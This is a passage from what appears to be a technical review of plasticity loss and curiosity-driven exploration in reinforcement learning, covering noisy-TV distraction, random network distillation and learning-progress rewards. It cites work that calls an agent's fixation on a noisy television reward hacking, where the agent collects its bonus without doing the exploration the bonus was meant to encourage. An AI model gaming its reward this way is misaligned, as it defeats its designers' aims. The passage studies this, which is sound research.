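L = E_x Σ_i (g_i(x; θ) − β·g_i(x; θ_0))²

Here g_i is the output of head i, and θ_0 and θ are the starting and current parameters. The experiments used ten heads, β = 100 to amplify the original outputs, and a weight of 0.1 on this loss. A network can't keep this loss low if its features have collapsed.

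InFeR improved Rainbow's overall results across the 57 games, mostly through gains in games where Rainbow was far below human level. It slowed learning in others, such as *Asteroids*, but doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced these slowdowns and sometimes reversed them. Giving Rainbow a set of fixed random features did not help, so InFeR must work by changing how the earlier layers learn.

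The most striking result was in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Double DQN, which explores only by taking an occasional random action, scored zero throughout training. With InFeR, it overtook standard Rainbow in the last 40 million frames. There are two possible explanations, and the score isn't enough to tell which is right. The agent may have been finding rewards by chance all along without being able to learn from them, or InFeR may have led it to rewards more often by keeping its value estimates from becoming uniform, which could change its choices.

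### Telling lost plasticity from failed exploration

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, devised a test that comes closer to separating them. They stop training partway, freeze the final layers h_θ, and add two identical copies of a new random network, one trainable and one frozen:

output = h_θ(x) + h_θ′₁(x) − h_θ′₂(x)

The two copies cancel at first, so the agent behaves exactly as before, and the number of trainable parameters stays the same. If the agent then learns faster than an unmodified copy of itself, lost plasticity was probably holding it back.

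In the Atari game *Phoenix*, the injection doubled the final score of a Double DQN agent that had stopped improving. It made no difference in *Assault*, where the agent had also stopped improving. At a score of around 2,800, *Assault* starts to require an action that was not useful before, and the agent had not discovered it. The two learning curves look alike, so a plateau under sparse reward isn't enough to show that the network is damaged.

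Another comparison is needed to show that an unrewarding history does harm. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical small language models on a simple game. In each pair, one copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Reference copies did no reward learning. All the copies then learned a new task.

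Copies whose rewards depended on their answers gained 3.81 percentage points more on the new task than the reference copies. Their twins, which received uninformative rewards, gained only 0.56 points more than the reference copies (95% interval −0.22 to 1.50). Comparing the twins only with each other would have made uninformative reward look harmful, but its main effect was that the copies missed a benefit. Much of that benefit could have come from practising the rewarded answers, though an advantage remained in another experiment where both copies trained on identical answers. The first phase lasted only 64 updates on a model that had already learned a great deal, so it doesn't test what millions of unrewarded steps do to a new network.

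### What later work revises

Feature rank has not held up as a general explanation for plasticity loss. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained 128 DQN agents on tasks built from image classification, including one that gave reward only for correctly identifying a single class. Every 5,000 steps, they measured plasticity by testing how well a copy of each network could fit new random targets. Feature rank correlated weakly with plasticity, and whether the correlation was positive or negative depended on the reward structure. The number of inactive units was no better as a predictor.

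Networks that had trained longer still made progress on new targets, but more slowly. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the error changes as the weights move. A sharply curved loss makes large updates unstable. Their evidence does not rule out the collapse seen in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it means a falling rank is not a reliable sign of lost plasticity elsewhere.

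*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger counterexample. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, more than three quarters of the units in the value network were dormant, yet the agents kept improving. Runaway growth in the value estimates distinguished the failed runs in other tasks. Still, periodic resets improved the HalfCheetah agents' returns in all six paired runs, so the agents had room to improve. HalfCheetah also rewards speed at every step, so its agents never lacked a learning signal.

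*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) identifies several independent causes of plasticity loss, including growing weights, shifts in the inputs to hidden units, and large prediction targets. An agent without reward should largely avoid the last cause, because its targets stay near zero. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that no earlier explanation held in every setting it examined. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues write in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that there is still no consensus on the causes.

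Grieco and colleagues also connect plasticity loss to the loss of randomness described in the previous section. They study agents that draw continuous actions from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. As σ shrinks, the gradients grow roughly in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature to 1/σ², so halving σ roughly quadruples the curvature. An agent that settles on one behaviour too early may be unlikely to find a better one, and harder to retrain if it does.

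Lack of variety early in training can have a similar effect. Agents usually store their experience and replay it, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the earliest steps are replayed most, so the network can overfit to them. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines an extreme case in which making 100,000 updates on about 2,000 early steps markedly slowed an agent's later learning. Randomly altering the images during training prevented most of the damage and helped agents recover afterwards.

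### Resets and normalization

The most direct repair is to reset some or all of the network's weights and have the agent relearn from its stored experience. Layer normalization instead keeps the average and spread of each layer's signals fixed. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues found that it preserved plasticity well in their small tasks and improved Double DQN's scores across the 57 Atari games, though they could not show that better plasticity caused the higher scores.

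Neither is a complete cure. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026), networks with layer normalization still lost plasticity in all ten runs on a sequence of image tasks. In *Disentangling the Causes*, one network lost plasticity with layer normalization alone but kept its plasticity when training also penalized large weights. In a walking task where 17 of 32 runs had failed without layer normalization, Bu and colleagues found that adding it prevented runaway value estimates but lowered the median return.

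Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested network resets and layer normalization as remedies for plasticity loss on three simulated movement tasks with noisy observations. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps worked better alone than combined with layer normalization at all three noise levels. Plasticity loss was worst early in training, and noise accelerated it in the harder tasks. In the easiest task, noise left the networks more plastic, possibly because it stopped them from settling on a simple behaviour too soon.

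These experiments show that researchers can often restore an agent's ability to learn. But if the agent has never found a reward, it will relearn from the same unrewarded experience after a reset, so its targets will still be zero.

### Critical periods in image networks

Some early deficits are harder to undo. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested whether image classifiers have critical periods like those of animals, early windows in which a sensory deficit can cause permanent impairment. To imitate a cataract, they shrank 32-by-32-pixel images to 8 by 8 and enlarged them again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a varying number of epochs (passes through the training images), they switched to clear images and trained for another 160 epochs, so every network saw the same number of clear images.

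If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times that of a network never trained on blurred images. A 40-epoch blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while the network was learning fastest, and little or none when it began late. The effect also appeared in other types of network and when the learning rate stayed constant.

Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels had no lasting effect. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about real images. Achille and colleagues suggest that networks trained on blurred images learn that fine detail doesn't exist. Networks trained on blur for too long relied on their upper layers and never developed the detail-sensitive filters found in normal networks.

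They chose noise over a blank image because, they write, a network that sees only a constant blank input quickly becomes trivial and can't learn from new data. They report no measurements for the blank input, which is the closest parallel to an agent whose value targets are always zero, since in both cases the network can succeed without distinguishing between inputs. The noise condition was much more demanding because the network had to memorize a label for each pattern.

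These results resemble findings in animals, but only loosely. As in the networks, longer deprivation leads to worse vision in kittens with one eye closed from birth, and sensitivity to deprivation peaks early. Rearing animals in darkness can lengthen the critical period and do less harm than other kinds of deprivation, much as noise did less harm than blur. But Achille and colleagues compared blurring a network's whole input with closing one eye, and compared object recognition with the ability to see fine stripes. They acknowledge that the resemblance does not make such networks a valid model of the brain. The networks also took no actions, so the experiment provides evidence about how early deprivation affects perception, but not about how it affects motivation.

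*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) uses networks with two input pathways, which is closer to the case of one bad eye. When the researchers blurred one pathway's input for long enough, they could no longer decode usable information from that pathway.

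## Why curious agents fix on noise when little else is new

When a task rarely or never rewards an agent, researchers often add an intrinsic reward. A popular kind rewards the agent for its own prediction errors, and researchers usually call an agent trained this way curious. In an environment with little to discover, the largest and longest-lasting errors may come from something random.

### Paying an agent for its errors

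Prediction-error curiosity needs a forward model, a network f that takes the current state and the chosen action and predicts the next state. The intrinsic reward is the size of its error:

r_int = ‖f(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖²

The forward model learns from the agent's experience, so its errors shrink in places the agent visits often and stay large in places it has rarely seen. Rewarding the agent for finding large errors should therefore lead it to unfamiliar places. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a reward in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) writes this reward with the distance rather than its square. Other versions use the surprisal, −log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), which is large when the model gave a low probability to the state that followed.

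All these versions reward the agent as much for errors caused by irreducible noise as for errors that more experience could remove. Suppose a room contains a fixed corner and a screen that shows +1 or −1 at random each time the agent looks. The model's squared error at the corner is 1/n after n visits. At the screen, the best forecast is the average, 0, which is wrong by 1 every time. A model that has estimated the average from n visits does slightly worse, with an expected squared error of 1 + 1/n. After 100 visits to each, the agent's reward is 0.01 for looking at the corner and, on average, 1.01 for looking at the screen.

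The less there is to learn elsewhere, the sooner the screen becomes the agent's best option. Suppose the error at each new place is 10/n on the nth visit, instead of 1/n. Each place then gives more reward than the screen for about nine visits, so ten such places give the agent about 90 steps of more rewarding exploration, and 1,000 places give it about 9,000. Only an endless supply of new places would keep the screen from eventually becoming the best option.

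Schmidhuber saw the problem in 1991 too. According to *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), he proposed rewarding the fall in prediction error over time, an approach the next section covers. His later example of an agent watching white noise on a television became the standard illustration of the noisy-TV problem.

The preference for noise comes from the objective, so better training would not remove it. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a machine whose alarm either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine or play with the display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display blank from then on. If the agent plays instead, the display keeps showing digits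 and colours. The agent's button presses set the digit, and a fair coin sets the colour. The agent already knows this rule, so it learns nothing from the display.

Either choice brings two bits of surprise at the start. After that, the active display adds another bit with each update, while the blank one adds none. If surprisal is the reward, every optimal policy skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor. The proof covers only policies that maximise the reward exactly, and an agent in training might never find one.

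### Leaving out what the agent cannot affect

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to keep the reward for prediction errors but remove the attraction to noise. They give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It is nearly impossible to predict where every leaf will move, so an agent that predicts raw pixels would stay curious about the leaves forever, even though they don't affect it.

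"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" divides everything that changes an agent's view into things the agent can control, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle someone else is driving), and things it cannot control that do not affect it (such as leaves moving in a breeze). The curiosity reward should depend on the first two kinds and not on the third.

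Their method learns what to ignore. An encoder φ turns each image into a list of features. An inverse model g then takes the features of two consecutive images and guesses which action the agent took between them:

â_t = g(φ(s_t), φ(s_{t+1}))

Leaves move in the same way whether the agent turns left or right, so they give no clue to its action and the encoder has no reason to record them. The forward model predicts these inverse-dynamics features instead of pixels, and its error, scaled by a constant η, is the reward:

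r_int = (η/2)·‖f(φ(s_t), a_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze from the video game *Doom*, where the only reward was for finding a vest at least 270 steps away. They replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still reached a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same task without the noise.

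Inverse-dynamics features also helped when there was no noise. Predicting images pixel by pixel is hard even when nothing in them is random. With the vest 350 steps away, the pixel-predicting agent never found it in three runs, while the agent with inverse-dynamics features found it in two of three.

In the noise test, the same part of the view was noisy wherever the agent went, so the noise could drown out useful prediction errors but could not draw the agent to a particular place. The experiment did not show what an agent would do with a source of noise that it could seek out.

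### A television with a remote control

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction-error curiosity as their only reward. Agents with inverse-dynamics features still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers saw no fixation on noise in any of the games, so they built an environment to produce it.

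The experiment began with a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, but agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, both with inverse-dynamics features and with features from a network with fixed random weights. In long enough runs, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, so the distraction was not always permanent, at least for agents that also had a goal to find.

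The television can hold a curious agent's attention with a limited set of programmes. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent may have seen every show on every channel and still be unable to predict which one will come next. The screen in the worked example has only two pictures, yet the agent's curiosity reward for watching it never falls below 1.

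*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes state noise, which is already present, from action-triggered noise, which the agent sets off. Inverse-dynamics features can remove state noise, such as the flicker of a television that is always on, because random flicker gives no clue to what the agent did. But if the picture changes only when the agent presses a button, the features retain the change, because it is the best evidence that the agent pressed the button.

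The encoder processes each image separately, so the inverse model can detect the change only if the features record what was on the screen before and after. The forward model then has to predict the features of a randomly chosen picture, and it keeps failing. In the scheme of Pathak and colleagues, the television now counts as something the agent can control, although the agent controls only when the picture changes, not what appears.

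Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the same weakness in other environments. In MiniGrid maps of four and six rooms, they made an otherwise useless action fill about half of the next observation with random values. Agents rewarded for raw prediction error then visited far fewer distinct states than they did without the noise. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Agents with inverse-dynamics features had done better than pixel-predicting agents in the unaltered games, but the extra action distracted them too.

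Researchers have since proposed many ways to filter out such noise, but Hou and colleagues still described the problem as open in 2025. The next section compares these methods.

### Random network distillation

Two months after the television experiment, a team with several of the same members proposed a reward that requires no forecast of the future. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ learns to copy the target's output on the observations the agent has collected. The reward for an observation x is the copying error:

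r_int = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so this error should be large for unfamiliar observations and small for familiar ones.

Burda and colleagues list four reasons a prediction error can be high. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack necessary information or be too simple for the task, or training may have failed to find the best available model. Only the first reason means that a place is unfamiliar to the agent. Random network distillation (RND) removes the errors caused by randomness, because its target network always gives the same output for the same picture. It also removes those caused by an unsuitable model, because its predictor network can match the target, but errors from imperfect training remain.

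This works well for the screen that shows +1 or −1. After 100 looks, the agent has seen each of the two pictures about 50 times. If the copying error for each picture falls as 1/n, the bonus for watching the screen is about 0.02 instead of 1.01. But if the screen creates a new picture every time, the error may stay high. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) draws a similar contrast between a television that flips among a few preset images and one that shows an infinite series of new ones. It treats watching the television as reward hacking, meaning that the agent collects the bonus without doing the exploration that the bonus was supposed to encourage.

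Bhaskara and Wang tested endless noise in a 30-by-30 grid. In one half, each square had its own fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, squares showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agents received no task reward. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well each agent's forward model predicted the fixed patterns, averaging over five runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Final error on the fixed patterns |
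|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, given the pattern | 6.84 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |

A model that had learned nothing and predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5 = 7.07. The agents rewarded for prediction error had errors no lower than that. They stopped visiting the learnable half within a few thousand steps.

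RND did almost as badly when its input was the pattern, but slightly better than random movement when its input was the agent's position. Its protection against noise therefore depends on which input the designer chooses. Visit counts also did poorly even though they spread the agent's visits widely, so an intrinsic reward can fail without attracting the agent to noise. The grid was a severe test in one respect, since half of it was noise and every agent started there.

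Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that their photograph button trapped RND agents too. They suggest that RND remains vulnerable when the noise source can produce many new states.

### Fixation that nobody built in

In the experiments with televisions, photograph buttons and random patterns, the researchers supplied the noise. The results show what behaviour these rewards encourage when noise is easy to reach, but not that a poor environment will produce such fixation on its own. Showing that would require cases where nobody added a distractor.

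Burda and colleagues tested RND on *Montezuma's Revenge* against agents that were identical except that their curiosity reward was the error of a forward model. The forward-model agents ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. They averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for agents with no curiosity reward.

The cause was sticky actions, a common test setting in which the game sometimes randomly repeats the agent's previous action to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. In most places an extra step hardly changes what the agent sees, but at the edge of a room it determines which room the agent sees next. The agent had found the place where a little randomness caused the largest errors. Similar behaviour appeared in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

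Mavor-Parker and colleagues spotted another case in published videos of an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity playing *Bank Heist*. In this game, the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which appear in new random positions when the player leaves a maze and re-enters it. The agent repeatedly left and re-entered while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also failed to predict.

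This behaviour raised the agent's score by accident, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. The researchers trained such an agent and found that its coverage of the maze fell sharply as its score rose. Anyone judging exploration by score would have thought the agent was improving. The behaviour was not fully degenerate by the definition used here, because it brought extrinsic reward.

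An agent can also fixate on events that are not random. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) trained agents to find a goal in three-dimensional mazes while carrying a laser-like gadget that was useless for the task. Agents with inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to keep firing it at the walls. Savinov and Lillicrap explain that a good enough model could predict the resulting marks, but that the agent doesn't know enough about the game's physics to do so. Events that are too hard for such an agent to predict therefore reward it as reliably as random ones.

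Once RND agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and climbed on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that agents may do this because dangerous situations are hard to reach, and so remain rarer in their experience than safer ones.

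Burda and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, based on watching the agents. If it is right, the attraction should fade with practice as the situations become familiar, whereas an agent with a forward model would stay attracted to a television showing random images. The agents also had little reason to avoid danger, because the intrinsic return continued past the end of a game and an agent that died lost only the time needed to get back.

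These cases show that agents can fixate even when nobody has deliberately added a distractor. But the games were not especially short of things to see, and each fixation depended on something unpredictable or rare that the agent could bring about repeatedly. None of these experiments kept the noise constant while varying how much else there was to learn. The claim that agents fixate sooner when there is little else to learn therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic of the corner and the screen. A bare environment that is also fully predictable would give the agent no noise to fix on, because the errors of a good forward model would shrink towards zero everywhere.

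### Running out of reward with places left to explore

A curious agent can also use up its intrinsic reward too early. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on curiosity alone in the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and then tested it on the third. It travelled an average distance of 319 without further training, but only 98 after more curiosity training on the third level. The agent could not get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict everything up to there, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

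The agent on the third level had reached an obstacle that it could not pass. *Go-Explore* describes how exploration can stall even when the agent has already found a route to unexplored territory. Each visit to a place nearly always lowers the intrinsic reward for the next. Suppose an agent starts every episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze, finds plenty of reward there and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze would still give plenty of reward, but the agent now gets almost none along the familiar path to it.

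By then, the agent's network has probably also lost the route, because training on new experience can overwrite what a network learned earlier. The Go-Explore paper calls this detachment. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on the same approach, adds that the agent must relearn the route from scratch, without the intrinsic reward that guided it at first. If it needed that reward to find the frontier the first time, it will probably not find it again.

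Replaying stored experience could in theory prevent detachment, but the store would have to be very large. Another option is to let the reward recover. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points to Dyna-Q+, an agent from 1990 whose bonus for a state grows with the time since its last visit. *Go-Explore* warns that if rewards slowly return, the agent may repeat the same cycle.

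The Go-Explore algorithm instead keeps an archive of promising states. It returns to one of them without exploring on the way, then explores from there. Without any game-specific knowledge, it averaged 43,763 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the best earlier methods based on intrinsic reward averaged around 11,500. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that detachment had held those methods back, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detachment. During its exploration phase, Go-Explore could restore the game to a saved state, so it didn't have to learn how to return there.

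## Curiosity that ignores noise, and what it does when nothing is left to learn

Researchers have proposed several curiosity rewards that exclude irreducible noise, including ensemble disagreement, variance subtraction, curiosity in hindsight and learning progress. The methods identify noise differently, but each reward should shrink towards zero once the agent has learned what it can. In a bare environment that happens early, and the agent's behaviour then depends on parts of the algorithm that have little to do with curiosity.

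### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models instead of one. Each starts from different random weights and learns from a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r_int = (1/k) Σ_i ‖f_i(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here f̄ is the average prediction of the k models. The models' predictions differ for places the agent has rarely visited, because the models have had little data from there. When an outcome is random, every model eventually predicts the same average, so their predictions match even though they are still wrong each time.

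In the example of the corner and the random screen, the variance among the models' estimates of the screen's average is about 1/n after n looks. The reward for watching is therefore about 0.01 after 100 looks, compared with 1.01 under prediction-error curiosity.

In the maze with the television and remote control, agents rewarded for disagreement did better than agents rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well. But the models need enough data to agree on an average, and rich noise makes that slow. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that ensembles coped with the noisy action in MiniGrid, but that in *Super Mario Bros.* random pixels distracted them considerably more than random photographs did. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) note in *Curiosity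 in Hindsight* that the models also often converge on the same outputs too early, which would end the reward while there was still something to learn.

### Subtracting the noise or explaining it afterwards

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use one network with two outputs. It predicts the next state, μ̂, and also how much each element of that state will vary, Σ̂. The reward is the prediction error minus the variance the network expected:

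r_int = ‖s_{t+1} − μ̂‖² − η·Tr(Σ̂)

Tr(Σ̂) is the sum of the predicted variances, and η is a weight. They call agents with this reward aleatoric mapping agents. The network learns by minimising, for each element j of the state,

(s_j − μ̂_j)² / σ̂_j² + λ·log σ̂_j²

Predicting a large variance σ̂² makes the first term smaller, and the second term stops the network from treating everything as noise. If the network has learned the screen's variance correctly, the reward for watching it after 100 looks is 1.01 − 1 = 0.01. With η = 2, the value Mavor-Parker and colleagues used in their video-game experiments, the reward would be 1.01 − 2 = −0.99, so the agent would have a reason to avoid the screen.

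The method's performance can depend heavily on λ. In a MiniGrid test with λ = 0.1, the agent found 100 new states without the noisy action and 92 with it. With λ = 1, it found 85 without the noisy action and 5 with it. The loss is smallest when the predicted variance equals the squared error divided by λ, so λ = 0.1 trains the network to predict ten times the true variance. The method apparently worked at that setting because it exaggerated the noise. The researchers also clipped the reward to between 0 and 1, so the exaggeration could not make it negative.

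Jarrett and colleagues take a different approach, which they explain with a bet on a die. A player who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed some other number. Given that fact, the loss follows from the rules, so a player who knows the rules would learn nothing from another bet.

In their method, a generator network sees the state, the action and what actually happened next, and produces a summary z of whatever was unpredictable. A second network, f, then reconstructs the next state with the help of z. Averaged over possible outcomes, the reward is

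r_int = w·‖s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t, z)‖² + log [p(z | s_t, a_t) / p(z)]

where w is a weight. The logarithm measures how much z depends on the state and action, and training pushes that dependence towards zero. Without this term, z could simply copy the next state, and the reward would vanish before the agent had learned anything. For the screen, z has to record only which picture appeared. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward falls to zero everywhere the agent goes, provided that the networks can represent the true dynamics and training finds the best parameters.

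They added this reward to *BYOL-Explore* (2022), a prediction-error method that forecasts learned features of future observations. One test used a small maze with no task reward, where doing nothing covered the agent's view with random pixels. The original agent repeatedly chose to do nothing. Its actions alone made it look passive, but it was seeking noise. The version with hindsight explored the whole maze as well as it had without the noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, the original agent made no progress on intrinsic reward alone, while the hindsight version reached most of the rooms. Both comparisons used three runs per method.

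### Rewarding improvement

The oldest proposal rewards an agent for reducing its prediction error rather than for the error itself. Hou and colleagues developed a recent version, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), inspired partly by evidence that people track their own learning progress.

LPM has two networks. The dynamics model f predicts the next observation o_{t+1} from the current observation and action, and updates every N steps. After update number τ, its error on a transition is the logarithm of the mean squared error:

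ε_t^(τ) = log MSE(o_{t+1}, f^(τ)(o_t, a_t))

The agent stores recent errors in a fixed-size queue, which held 100 entries in the maze experiment. At each update, the error model g learns from this queue to predict how large the error was before the dynamics model's latest update. The reward is the expected old error minus the actual new one:

r_int = g^(τ)(o_t, a_t) − ε_t^(τ)

The reward is zero until the queue is full. After that, the agent gets a positive reward for a transition that the dynamics model has just learned to predict better. For pure noise, the old and new errors are equal on average, so the reward averages zero, though individual rewards can fluctuate because each new error comes from one random outcome.

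Hou and colleagues link this reward to information gain, the change in a learner's beliefs about the model's parameters θ after seeing data D:

IG = KL(p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ))

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The paper proves that the intrinsic reward r_int is at least IG/c, where IG is the information gain and c is a positive constant. Under a further condition on the likelihood, r_int is zero exactly when IG is. The paper also proves that the comparison must use the old model's expected error, because comparing the new model with a single earlier set of parameters could give a negative reward for informative data.

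The proof supports LPM less than it seems to. Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but a lower bound does not guarantee that a larger reward means more information. With c = 1, the bound allows a reward of 2 for an information gain of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a gain of 0.9. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere, which is not true of a room with a fixed corner and a random screen. Finally, the theorem averages the old error over all the parameters that were plausible beforehand, while the algorithm averages one network's recent errors.

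Information gain is a sound target in many cases. Viteri and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of possible worlds, each with nonzero prior probability, total information gain is always higher for a strictly more informative policy. Similar rewards lack this guarantee. Suppose four coin flips are hidden, and the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's beliefs about the 16 possible results. The agent gets a reward of 1.875 for revealing all four at once. It gets 3 for revealing three of them one at a time, even though it never learns the fourth.

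### How Learning Progress Monitoring performed

The first test, noisy MNIST, involved no choices by an agent. A network sees a handwritten digit and predicts the next image. A 0 is always followed by the same image again, while a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward reached zero for both kinds of transition after about 150 training steps. Variance subtraction took about 400 steps, and along the way it gave one kind a higher reward than the other. EDT, a method that rewards states unlike those seen earlier in the episode, kept giving a higher reward for the random transitions.

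In the second test, agents without task reward explored a three-room maze with 2,176 possible states. One version had no noise, one had a wall of random pixels, and one had an idle action that replaced the view with a random photograph. LPM had the highest average coverage, at 1,347.6 states. Hou and colleagues write that its coverage was highest "across all environments", but EDT did slightly better without noise. The caption to their results gives EDT the best score in that condition, at 1,276.1 states. LPM's average and its scores of 1,434.0 with the noisy wall and 1,340.0 with the photographs imply about 1,269 without noise. LPM also covered more states with noise than without, which avoiding noise cannot explain.

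The Mountain Car results show the trade-off more clearly. Hou and colleagues removed the original rewards and placed three reward points at random. In the noisy version, the agent had a second control. Setting it above zero froze the car and showed the agent random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. The table gives the share of 100 regions of position and speed that each method visited, averaged over five runs. EME is another method based on distances between states.

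| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Variance subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Without noise, four of the six rivals covered more ground than LPM, so a designer who expects a predictable environment has little reason to choose LPM on this evidence. LPM's coverage fell the least when noise was available, but its lead over ensemble disagreement is uncertain because its result with noise had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Part of each drop may also have a cause other than attraction to noise, since an agent that used the extra control at random on half its steps would freeze the car for those steps.

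LPM had the best score in four of six Atari comparisons, which covered three games with and without a noisy action. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME, the best method in *Space Invaders* without noise, scored zero when noise was added. In a MiniGrid task with deadly lava, LPM did about as well as inverse-dynamics curiosity.

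### When every choice pays the same

None of these tests put an LPM agent in a world it had already learned completely, but the corner and the screen illustrate what the objective would reward there. After 100 visits, one more visit reduces the squared error at the corner from 1/100 to 1/101, an improvement of about 0.0001. At the screen, the error falls by the same amount, from 1 + 1/100 to 1 + 1/101. An agent rewarded for the fall in raw error therefore has no reason to prefer either. The total reward is also limited, because the improvements after the first visit add up to no more than 1 at each place, however long the agent stays.

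LPM changes this result because its logarithm rewards proportional improvement. The 101st visit earns a reward of about 0.01 at the corner and 0.0001 at the screen, so the agent would keep favouring the corner long after it had learned almost everything there. It would become indifferent only after about 10,000 visits, when the corner's reward had fallen to 0.0001.

In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) point out that if every reward is zero, any policy is optimal. The same is true if every action earns the same reward and the agent cannot change how long an episode lasts. So an agent that no longer fixates on noise, in an environment with nothing left to learn, is indifferent between exploring, standing still and watching the screen.

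An agent can be indifferent between actions even when they affect what it knows. In the alarm machine that Viteri and colleagues analyse, an agent that skips the inspection can still listen for the alarm. Over an unlimited run without discounting, it gains two bits of information in total, the same as an agent that inspects. But at any fixed time, an agent that skipped the inspection and has heard nothing can't tell whether the alarm is late or will never sound. With any discounting, inspecting scores higher, so whether an agent is indifferent can depend on how the designer adds up its rewards.

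The indifference argument is a derivation, but researchers have measured several rewards running out. *RIDE* reports that visit-count, inverse-dynamics and random network distillation (RND) rewards fell to very low values early in training on a hard MiniGrid task. Jarrett and colleagues found that an RND agent reached all four areas of their small maze, but its performance dropped suddenly after about 400,000 steps. They attribute the drop to vanished rewards, which left the agent with no incentive to do anything.

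Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that their agents in *Super Mario Bros.* also explored less after reaching a peak, as did agents they trained for longer with other curiosity rewards. In *Bank Heist*, one of their five pixel-based agents with variance subtraction stopped exploring, while the other four explored well. These results fit the argument, but they show a drop in exploration, which could come from an agent wandering at random as well as from one standing still.

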